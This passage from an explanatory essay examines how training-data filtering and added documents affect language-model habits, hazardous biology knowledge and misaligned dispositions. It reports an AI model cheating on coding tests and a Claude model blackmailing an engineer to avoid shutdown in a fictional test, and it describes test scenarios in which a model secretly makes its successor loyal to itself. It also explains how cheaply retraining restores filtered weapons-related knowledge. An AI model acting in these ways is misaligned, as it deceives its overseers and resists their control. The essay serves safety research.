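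The filter matters more over several generations of models. If the next model inherits the rate of 1 in 50 through reused answers and is then trained with the same reward, it will mention goblins in nearly 30% of its answers. If the developer filters the reused answers every time, each new model starts at 1 in 10,000 and the reward raises it only to 1 in 500. So filtering can stop the habit from growing from one model to the next, but it can't push the rate below what a single round of reward produces.

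In principle, a filter could prevent the habit by reducing the model's starting rate of saying "goblin" to zero, since reinforcement learning only reinforces what the model generates. But models learn the word from fairy tales and fantasy novels in pretraining, and deleting all of those to remove a verbal tic would be absurd. It also might not help, because if the reward favors playfulness rather than the word itself, the model can get the same reward by mentioning other creatures, such as raccoons.

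Removing the reward without filtering the data would not be enough either. The multiplier would fall to 1, but the model would still learn the habit from mentions of goblins in its fine-tuning examples. So OpenAI was probably right to remove the reward and filter the data, though it hasn't shown how much each contributed.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an older case in which an OpenAI team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. The reward gave especially high scores to descriptions of wedding parties, and the model learned to steer every text towards one, whatever the prompt. The weddings came from the model's own attempts during training, so there was no stored collection of wedding stories to filter out. If the word "wedding" had been banned, the model could still have learned to describe another cheerful event that scored highly.

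Changing the training setup can reduce repetitive wording directly. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 11.51 on a measure of repeated phrases, where lower is better. Reinforcement learning with one kind of reward raised the score to 13.58, while a method that compared answers in pairs and introduced the training material in stages lowered it to 7.52. Because the two methods differed in both reward and staging, the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reward.

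A stronger penalty β would also shrink the multiplier, but it holds back the improvements the developer wants. Zhao and colleagues found this with a model that learned to cheat on coding tests in 42% to 55% of its answers. An ordinary penalty prevented the cheating but also most of the gain in accuracy. A penalty applied only to the model's behavior without a system prompt cut cheating to at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain.

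### Other stock phrases

The cause of a stock phrase is often harder to find than the cause of the goblins. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) discusses research by Juzek and Ward on why models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They found no evidence that the raw training data was responsible. Their tests were consistent with the overuse coming from post-training on human preferences, but they left the question open. If preferences are the cause, deleting web pages that contain "delve" would remove a lot of decent writing for very little benefit.

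Deletion should work better when text in the training data is the only cause of the habit. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on answers from another company's chatbot, and some of those answers introduce the chatbot by name. The new model may then introduce itself by the wrong name. If no reward favors that introduction, a filter that deletes these examples removes most of the cause. How much of the habit remains depends on the filter's recall, because an answer can imply the same identity without the name, and on how many of the chatbot's conversations were in the pretraining data.

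Some stock phrases also reflect a tendency that can remain after the phrase is gone. An assistant that no longer writes "great question" may still flatter the user in other words. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about lists of banned phrases, which can change a model's wording without changing its judgments.

### The habit in later models

There is little public evidence on whether the goblin habit returned after GPT-5.5. A review by Wu and colleagues, covering the period up to October 1, 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and recommends a prompt telling the model to avoid "delve", "Bottom Line:" and other expressions. The guide doesn't mention goblins, which may mean the habit has faded, but a developer guide is unlikely to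 list every quirk.

Prompts suppress a habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests and then instructed it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of them, whereas the original model had accepted none. Users can also sometimes switch the instruction off. For example, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin ban.

Testing whether a habit is gone is also difficult, because a small test can easily miss a rare habit. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of failed attempts to get GPT models to say "goblin" in simple one-question chats, although traffic from the model-comparison site LM Arena had provided evidence of the habit. If a model mentions goblins in 1 of 500 answers, a tester who reads 100 of them has an 82% chance of finding none and would wrongly conclude that the filter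 had worked.

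## Removing specialist knowledge from a model

Reinforcement learning only strengthens answers that a model already produces. A reward could make OpenAI's models overuse "goblin" because they already knew the word, but it can't so easily teach a model a technical fact it has never read. Deleting training text should therefore remove specialist knowledge more permanently than a verbal habit, if a word list can find the text that teaches that knowledge.

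### Why technical knowledge suits a word list

It is hard to write about a technical subject in any detail without using its terms, so a list of those terms can reach high recall. A laboratory manual, for example, would be useless if it never named its materials or instruments. Insults are harder to catch with a word list because even a vicious one may contain only everyday words.

Precise facts are also hard to infer from general text. A model can learn rudeness from millions of pages, but the melting point of an obscure alloy appears in only a few places and doesn't follow from grammar or common sense. A model can sometimes infer a missing fact from scattered hints, but this is harder than learning it from text that states it directly.

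The filter doesn't have to catch every page, because models often fail to learn facts they rarely see. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes a threshold frequency for learning facts, which depends on the size of the model. Suppose that n documents state a fact, that the filter removes a share r of them, and that a model needs to see the fact about t times. The filter then keeps the model ignorant if

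n(1 − r) < t

If 1,000 documents state the fact and a keyword list catches 98% of them, 20 remain. That is enough for a model that learns the fact from 10 exposures, but not for one that needs 50. If larger models need fewer exposures, the same list may work on a small model and fail on a large one.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

*Deep Ignorance* tested its blocklist on models of 6.9 billion parameters. The list flagged any document containing at least two of its terms. The "strong" filter deleted every flagged document, about one in twelve in pretraining. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in the annealing phase, which had more scientific papers, it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them.

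The researchers measured the target knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-way multiple-choice questions that are fairly harmless themselves but concern biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a "cloze" version, which shows the model the options separately and checks which one it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

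| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List, then classifier ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List, then classifier | List, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List, then classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

On the cloze questions, every filter lowered the model's score to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, the filters removed only 35% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The researchers suspect the filtered models still use tricks to pick the most likely option, though some of the remaining score could come from knowledge of ordinary biology.

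Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions did not explain the filtered models' lower scores. After training on almost 99,000 documents in that format, the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

The four filtered models score about the same, so the plain list has no clear advantage over the list with a classifier. Many of the documents the list deleted therefore probably taught the model little about the target.

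The experiment removed fairly shallow knowledge, since the unfiltered model scored only 43%. Llama 3.1 8B, a commercial model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the same questions. The experiment doesn't show how well the list would work on a model that had learned the subject thoroughly.

### What the models lost in ordinary biology

The general score averages four tests, including MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score from 44.9% to 43.2%, while the score with the weak filter was 44.8%. The scientific documents that replaced the deleted ones under the weak filter may explain the difference, but it could also be chance, since there was only one training run per filter.

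The weak filter's higher general score is probably not a real benefit. Nearly all of the increase comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. The LAMBADA score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%, but the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on the same test elsewhere in the paper.

An average over 57 subjects can also hide a loss in biology. If a filter lowered the scores in four biological subjects by 10 points each and changed nothing else, the average would fall by only 0.7 points. The researchers tested high-school and college biology separately but show those scores only in a chart. Their conclusion that filtering caused no observed harm is limited to unrelated abilities.

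Samples of the deleted documents show that even the weak filter removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by Covid-19, a report on oil prices during the pandemic and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. A model can easily do without these. But most of the documents deleted from the annealing data were scientific papers, and the samples include ordinary medical research on Crohn's disease and lung transplants. If the filter harmed any useful knowledge, it was more likely to be in medicine than in the other subjects.

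### Retraining a filtered model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the subject that was filtered out. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training its filtered models on scientific papers about the target subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best existing post-training safeguards.

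One of those safeguards was Circuit Breaking, which trains a finished model so that its activations become scrambled whenever it processes the target subject. Before any retraining, it worked slightly better than filtering, as measured by the multiple-choice questions. But further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid it, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. One would expect this if Circuit Breaking hides knowledge that is still in the parameters, whereas a filtered model has to learn the facts from the beginning.

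The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about the subject to the annealing data. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the added text made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

Resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining is cheap to overcome. The retraining used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50, assuming that a suitable dataset is already available. *Deep Ignorance* agrees that the computing is cheap but argues that the data is the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle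 would largely disappear if someone shared a suitable dataset.

### Knowledge and willingness

*Deep Ignorance* also examined whether filtering gives lasting protection against behaviors that need no special knowledge. It tested two existing 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had built for *Safety Pretraining*, one ordinary and one trained on data filtered to remove harmful text. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the model complied more fully and competently with harmful requests.

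| Test | Ordinary model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Prompt with examples of compliance | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Full fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Filtering seemed to work until someone tried to get around it. The researchers suggest that it gives lasting protection only against behavior that requires precise information. Complying with a request is mostly a matter of style, which a model can learn from a few examples.

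Judging by its file name, the filtered model was also trained on rewritten harmful text, refusals and warning tags, as in Maini and colleagues' full method. The differences between the two models could therefore come from filtering or any of these additions. Both models are also small, so the suggestion is plausible but this test doesn't settle it.

### Whether a list adds anything to a classifier

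In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers used a word list alongside classifiers to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They listed names that call for extra caution and scored each document by how densely those names occurred. This method took the least compute of those they tried. They then trained models from scratch on data filtered in three ways: with a small fine-tuned classifier, with that classifier and the list, and with that classifier and a large model that classified documents according to written instructions.

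Adding the list of names to the classifier did not consistently improve the trade-off between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping ordinary knowledge of chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier was already catching most of the documents that contained those names. They didn't train a model on data filtered with the list alone, so the study shows only what a list adds to a good classifier.

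Adding the large model made the result worse, even though it had been the best at telling harmful documents from harmless ones in a preliminary test. That test used documents written by a language model, and these documents may differ too much from real web pages.

The chosen filter used the fine-tuned classifier alone. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. The relative reduction is

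(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on their tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose at this threshold. Stricter thresholds mainly lowered performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. The reduction is smaller than most in *Deep Ignorance*, but the models and the range of subjects differ too much to conclude that the blocklist was the better filter.

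### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter can remove a dangerous paragraph only by deleting the whole article. Rathi and Radford avoided this by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related field. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaces those tokens, so the model neither reads them nor is trained to predict them.

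A blocklist would be a poor way to select tokens. It would treat "virus" the same way whether the word referred to an illness or a computer program. If it contained "catheter", it would hide that word in "insert the catheter" but leave the rest of the instruction. Rathi and Radford instead trained a 224-million-parameter classifier that uses the text on both sides of each token. They labeled its training examples using features inside a larger model that respond to medical content, then extended the labels to neighboring tokens to cover whole phrases.

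To compare how much token filtering and document filtering damage related knowledge, they trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology, which means the models retained more of that neighboring subject.

They expressed the size of the effect as a compute slowdown. Let C be the compute used to train a filtered model, and C* the compute with which an *unfiltered* model would reach the same loss on medical text. Then

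slowdown = C / C*

At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. With token removal, the fraction was less than 1/7,000.

The figure of 7,000 is approximate because it extends the trend beyond the range of model sizes that Rathi and Radford tested. Training compute in this experiment grew roughly with the square of model size, so a 7,000th of the compute corresponds to a model of about 20 million parameters, and the smallest model they trained had 61 million. Such ratios also look dramatic because loss falls slowly as compute (C) grows. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean one 19% higher.

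Other tests support the basic result. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the researchers asked the token-filtered models common health questions, a judge model rated their answers as far less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. On the multiple-choice tests, token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and did not affect scores in other subjects.

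When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, which made the filter stricter, and by training larger models, which learn more from the remaining text. But stricter filters also made their models worse at everything to some degree.

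### Training against the deleted text

Filtering only withholds text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used some of the deleted text to push the model away from the subject during pretraining. Their classifier removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of all tokens, and they kept the top 5% as negative examples. In simplified form, an ordinary training step changes the parameters θ by

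θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)

where L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest and η is the step size. This makes the kept text more probable. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one in the opposite direction on the deleted text:

θ ← θ + cη∇L(deleted text)

The added step makes the medical text less probable, while the ordinary steps repair most of the damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects. The factor c sets the strength of the suppression and was 3 for the largest model.

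The table shows their results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The first column of figures gives the number of tokens from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, that each model needed in retraining to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The other columns give the increase in loss on correct answers, measured before this retraining.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Medical questions | Biology questions | Other subjects |
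|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filter | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filter, then unlearning | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Document filter with suppression | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Retraining took 20 times as long after suppression as after the document filter alone. Suppression also did relatively little damage to biology, where the loss rose about a seventh as much as on medical questions. With the document filter alone, it rose about a third as much. Collateral damage of this kind could have gone unnoticed in the general scores in *Deep Ignorance*.

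These token counts are far smaller than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two experiments measure different things. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning many of the facts needed to answer specialist questions. Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models on medical questions after longer retraining. By the end, the token-filtered model did as badly as the suppressed model, so the large advantage in predicting text didn't fully carry over to answering questions.

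In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal took 13 times as much retraining to undo as an unlearning method did, but document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. The tenfold advantage of filtering over unlearning in *Deep Ignorance* therefore doesn't hold for every document filter and every way of measuring recovery.

Suppression would probably work badly with a plain blocklist. A false positive in an ordinary filter removes one useful document from the training data, but with suppression it also trains the model against that document's contents. About half of what the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist flagged in tests was harmless, so a developer who used all the flagged documents as negative examples could train the model against a lot of ordinary medicine. Glarou and Jaggi avoided most of this risk by using only the highest-scoring documents, but they didn't test how much classifier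 errors matter.

### Model size and the quality of labels

Large developers need to know whether filtering still works on models much bigger than those in these experiments. So far, filtering has had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this for medical knowledge, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in models that process protein sequences instead of language.

Protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so Maiwald and colleagues could identify viral proteins without relying on keywords. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without these proteins in the training data. From the smallest size to the largest, the models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

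Even with these labels, further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was still at most about $80 for the largest model. A perfect list of words wouldn't solve this problem for text either, because the model could still learn the filtered material from further training.

The trend with model size could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses. None of these experiments used a model with more than 7 billion parameters.

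Another method, which depends less on perfect labels, is to train the model so that it learns the subject mostly in parameters that can be deleted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did this with a model trained on Wikipedia, where biology articles mainly changed a designated group of parameters. Deleting that group gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either of two filters, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Biology articles that lacked the right label still mostly changed the designated parameters, whereas a filter would have left those articles in the data for the whole model to learn from.

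Removable parts also help developers give different users different versions of a model. With filtering, each version needs its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes models of 800 million parameters with separate modules for sensitive subjects. These models came close to the results of filtering without the extra runs. The approach suits a company that keeps its models on its own servers, but a developer who publishes the parameters has to leave out the sensitive module.

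### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. *Deep Ignorance* showed this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper and asked both with and without that abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract, because they had kept their ability to read and reason, which a filter is supposed to preserve.

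Filtering is less effective when a model can search the web, because the model can look up what the filter removed. For such models, filtering is most useful when the information is hard to find or the developer also controls the search tool.

Adding Circuit Breaking to the filtered models made them resist answering even when they were given the abstract. The two defenses complement each other because filtering resists retraining, while Circuit Breaking resists supplied information. But none of the defenses worked when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the abstract.

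Rathi and Radford argue that filtering remains worthwhile even if a model can learn the missing subject from its prompt. The model would have to work through unfamiliar material at length in its written reasoning, which would give a monitoring program more chances to detect this. The argument is reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not for a downloaded model, because the user can run it without the monitor.

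## Removing a disposition by deleting text about misbehaving AI

Deceitfulness, unlike biology, has no vocabulary of its own, because people lie about all sorts of subjects, mostly in ordinary words. But one theory is that AI models learn to misbehave from stories and papers about misbehaving AI. If so, a developer could use a keyword filter to delete that material, since words such as "Skynet" and "superintelligence" are common in it.

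### The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner argued that text about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues ends its developers and users don't want, may help make models misaligned. Pretraining text contains a great deal about AI systems, from film plots in which they kill people to research papers on how they might deceive their developers. To predict such text, a model has to learn how an AI usually acts in it. Developers then tell the finished model that it is an AI assistant, and it may act the way those AIs do. The misalignment would be self-fulfilling because the warnings about it would help to cause it.

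The theory requires a model to adopt behavior described in its training data. Tice and colleagues connect this to out-of-context learning, in which a model learns a statement during training and later acts on it even when the prompt doesn't repeat it. The clearest example, according to AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, is a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained one copy of Claude on invented documents in which Claude constantly exploits flaws in its scoring rules, and another on documents in which it never does. The first copy then cheated more often on a difficult task.

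Some critics worry that AI takeover scenarios such as *AI 2027* make models more likely to misbehave. AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replies that post-training matters much more than pretraining. The Anthropic experiment used the documents in a separate round of fine-tuning, which gave them more influence than they would have had scattered through pretraining data. Even so, most of the extra cheating disappeared after any post-training that addressed the model's conduct. Turner also called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

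If the theory turns out to be right, AI Futures Project would rather developers clean their training data than everyone stop writing about dangerous AI. Chen and colleagues, whose classifier removed knowledge about weapons, suggested something similar in 2025. They proposed filtering out papers that describe effective ways for an AI to scheme or cheat, and documents that encourage such behavior, but they didn't try this.

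### What the blocklist deleted

Tice and colleagues tried filtering out text about misbehaving AI, using models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For the unfiltered comparison, they gave the pretrained baseline from *Deep Ignorance* the same kind of midtraining. Their blocklist caught all 230 labeled targets and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining documents, within their limit of 10%.

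Most of those documents can't have been about misbehaving AI. The list mainly caught articles and essays on science, software, biology and ecology, and military or government matters. The most common reason for deletion was the rule that combines a word such as "robot" with a negative word. The negative words include "goals", so the rule would delete a report on a robot football match.

General AI terms were the second most common reason for deleting a page, and "machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers" were among the most frequent matches. A transformer can be the design behind most language models or a piece of electrical equipment, and "LLM", another listed term, is also a law degree. Either word is enough to delete a page, whichever meaning it has there.

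Tice and colleagues print three of the deleted documents. One reports on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. Another is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free course on professional networking but includes a guest's remark that humans would always be in "genocidal conflict" with an equally intelligent species. The third warns developers against six harmful uses of AI. In a separate check, the language model GPT-5.1 also marked all three for removal, so they are probably among the list's better matches.

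The researchers consider the list too crude for a commercial model. They wanted to know whether text about AI affects a model's behavior at all, and missing some of it would have been worse than deleting too much. The list also removed neutral and favorable writing about AI, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of text about misbehaving AI.

### How the experiment measured a disposition

The test has 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*, and 1,503 from a textbook. The researchers asked each question in eight ways, with the options in both orders, so a model that guesses chooses the bad option half the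 time.

They also tested adding text to the training data. For each article question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents were written as news stories, research papers, lectures and film plots. For some models, one of these two sets made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers generated no documents for the textbook questions, which they held out to see whether the effect would spread to them.

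### The results

The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. "At the end" means the added documents came in a short extra stage after midtraining. Post-training was supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The post-trained models received the instruction "You are an AI assistant", which is close to the wording used for the models before post-training.

| Training data | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
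|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Unfiltered, good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Filtered, good AI added throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 8.8% |
| Unfiltered, good AI added in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| Filtered, good AI added in midtraining | 2.3% | 0.8% | 17.5% | 14.1% |
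| Unfiltered, good AI added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 13.5% |
| Filtered, good AI added at the end | 2.8% | 1.5% | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Unfiltered, bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Unfiltered, bad AI added in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% | 41.3% |
| Unfiltered, bad AI added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

Before post-training, the blocklist cut bad choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding documents about good AI, without deleting anything, cut them by about 35 points on both. Doing both reduced them slightly further in most cases, but not when the documents came at the end.

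After post-training, filtering still improved the models without added documents by 10 and 13 points, but it made much less difference in the models with added documents. Tice and colleagues conclude that the small extra benefit doesn't justify the trouble of filtering or the loss of useful text.

Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from changing the instruction. When the instruction only explained how to answer, without calling the model an AI, the unfiltered model chose the bad option on 34.9% of the article questions and 29.2% of the textbook questions. Calling it an AI assistant raised these rates by 6 and 10 percentage points, respectively, but raised the filtered model's rates by only about 1 point. This difference would follow if the unfiltered model had learned from its training text to expect AI to behave badly. However, the model trained throughout on documents about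 bad AI showed no such rise.

That model poses another problem for the simple version of the theory. After post-training, it chose the bad option 26.8% of the time, compared with 31.4% for the filtered model, even though its training data contained billions of extra tokens about misbehaving AI. This resembles the finding that some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct later. But when the bad documents came late, the model remained worse than the unfiltered one after post-training, and nobody has explained the difference.

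The blocklist did little measurable damage to general ability. Average scores on seven tests were 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.48 for the filtered one and 0.45 to 0.47 for the unfiltered models with good documents added. But the filtered model presumably lost most of its knowledge about AI, which none of the tests specifically measures, so it would be little help to someone who studies AI safety or drafts a law on AI.

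Adding text is also much cheaper than filtering for a developer who already has a model, because filtering requires pretraining again. One full training run cost about $35,000, even for a model this small. The extra stage at the end used only a billion tokens, half of them from the new documents, and generating a billion tokens of such documents cost about $500.

### Why adding examples may work better than deleting them

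Filtering can remove examples of AI behaving badly, but the model still has to respond when someone calls it an AI and gives it a choice. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model has seen almost no text about AI in high-stakes situations, so it probably doesn't know why an action might be harmful. The added documents often describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it, so the model sees both the action's appeal and the reason not to take it. The researchers offer this as an explanation and didn't test it separately.

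Another possible explanation is that the filtered model draws on other characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes the persona selection model, a theory that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If text about AI is missing, "You are an AI assistant" may mean little more than "You are an assistant", and human assistants in web text mostly do what their employers ask. This would explain why the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one but still made many bad choices. The explanation is an interpretation, since no experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* identifies the characters a model draws on. Anthropic also leaves open whether post-training gives models goals beyond those of a character, and whether the theory will still hold as post-training grows.

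A simplified calculation shows why deletion would have a limit if this is right. Suppose that a share w of the answers follows the example of bad AIs, which always choose the bad option, and that the rest follows other characters, which choose it at a rate m. Then

rate of bad choices = w + (1 − w)m

Perfect deletion reduces w to zero and leaves the rate at m. On the article questions m would be 31%, and w would have to be about 20% to produce the unfiltered model's 45%. Added examples of good AI can go lower, because they displace the other characters as well. If a share g of the answers follows good AIs, which never choose the bad option,

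rate of bad choices = (1 − g)(w + (1 − w)m)

To reach 9%, g would have to be about 80%, which is a lot of influence for 1% of the training text. This is plausible only because the documents closely resembled the questions.

Among models trained on filtered data, adding general stories about good AI had much less effect than adding the scenario documents. Tice and colleagues tried 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. They suggest the weaker effect may be because most of the text in the stories is plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision. The close match between the scenario documents and the questions may matter more than either explanation.

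### How much the experiment proves

That match is the main reason to doubt that adding documents helped as much as it appeared to. The improvement extended to the textbook questions, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote those too, in the same format and about similar dangers. The bad options are also easy to recognize. GPT-5.2 chose them 99% of the time when the researchers told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. A model could therefore learn which answer an AI is supposed to give without becoming any less likely to misbehave in a real task.

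The result for filtering doesn't have this problem, since the researchers didn't match the deleted text to individual questions, and filtering worked slightly better on the textbook questions. But they trained only one model per condition, at a single size, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between repeated runs. They also didn't train a model on data with a random 9% of documents deleted, so it is hard to be sure that the missing text about AI caused the improvement.

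Position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears, makes the unfiltered model look somewhat worse than it is. Always choosing the first option regardless of its content produces a rate of 50%, and the unfiltered model had the strongest position bias. On most prompts, the models chose the first option 40% to 60% of the time. A model at 60% could be choosing it automatically in a fifth of cases, which would raise a true rate of 31% to about 35%. So position bias probably explains only a few of the 14 points between the unfiltered and filtered models.

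Better ordinary training may also have much of the same effect. Tice and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size as theirs, whose post-training they had partly copied. It chose the bad option on 13.6% of the article questions, close to the 12.4% for their own model trained on unfiltered data with good documents added throughout. OLMo 3 differs from their models in many ways, including a stage of reinforcement learning that theirs lacked, but the comparison suggests that a developer might get a low score on this test without filtering or added documents.

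The effects persisted after the finished models were fine-tuned on 728 million tokens of quiz questions and Python code, with rates of bad choices staying about the same. But neither filtering nor added documents prevented emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad advice about a narrow topic makes a model behave badly in general.

### Attempts to repeat the result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the added documents on a larger reasoning model, about the size of o4-mini. The company trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about good AI, another on 230,000 about bad AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three copies with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

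On the two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences than in the original experiment. In conversations, the model trained on text about good AI and the model trained on text about bad AI behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

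OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the topic of misalignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behavior more easily during reinforcement learning. If so, deleting text about bad AI could remove something useful. But OpenAI didn't train a model on filtered data, so this is only indirect evidence against the blocklist.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training overrides such documents. They invented a setting in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by the lowest price. They trained one model, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters), on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted,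 the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored the lowest price, this rate fell to 13%. But in conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A model's answers about its principles can therefore be a poor predictor of its actions, which is another reason to be careful with two-choice questions.

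The researchers didn't test deletion either. But if 2% of the fine-tuning examples can override 190 million tokens of good documents, post-training can probably override much of what a model learned from bad ones too. That supports AI Futures Project's view that developers should worry more about post-training. It also means that a pretraining filter offers little protection if post-training rewards bad behavior.

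### What developers do instead

Anthropic has publicly adopted the approach of adding training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test, for example by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had mostly covered conversations, so when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on expectations about AI learned in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which fits this explanation.

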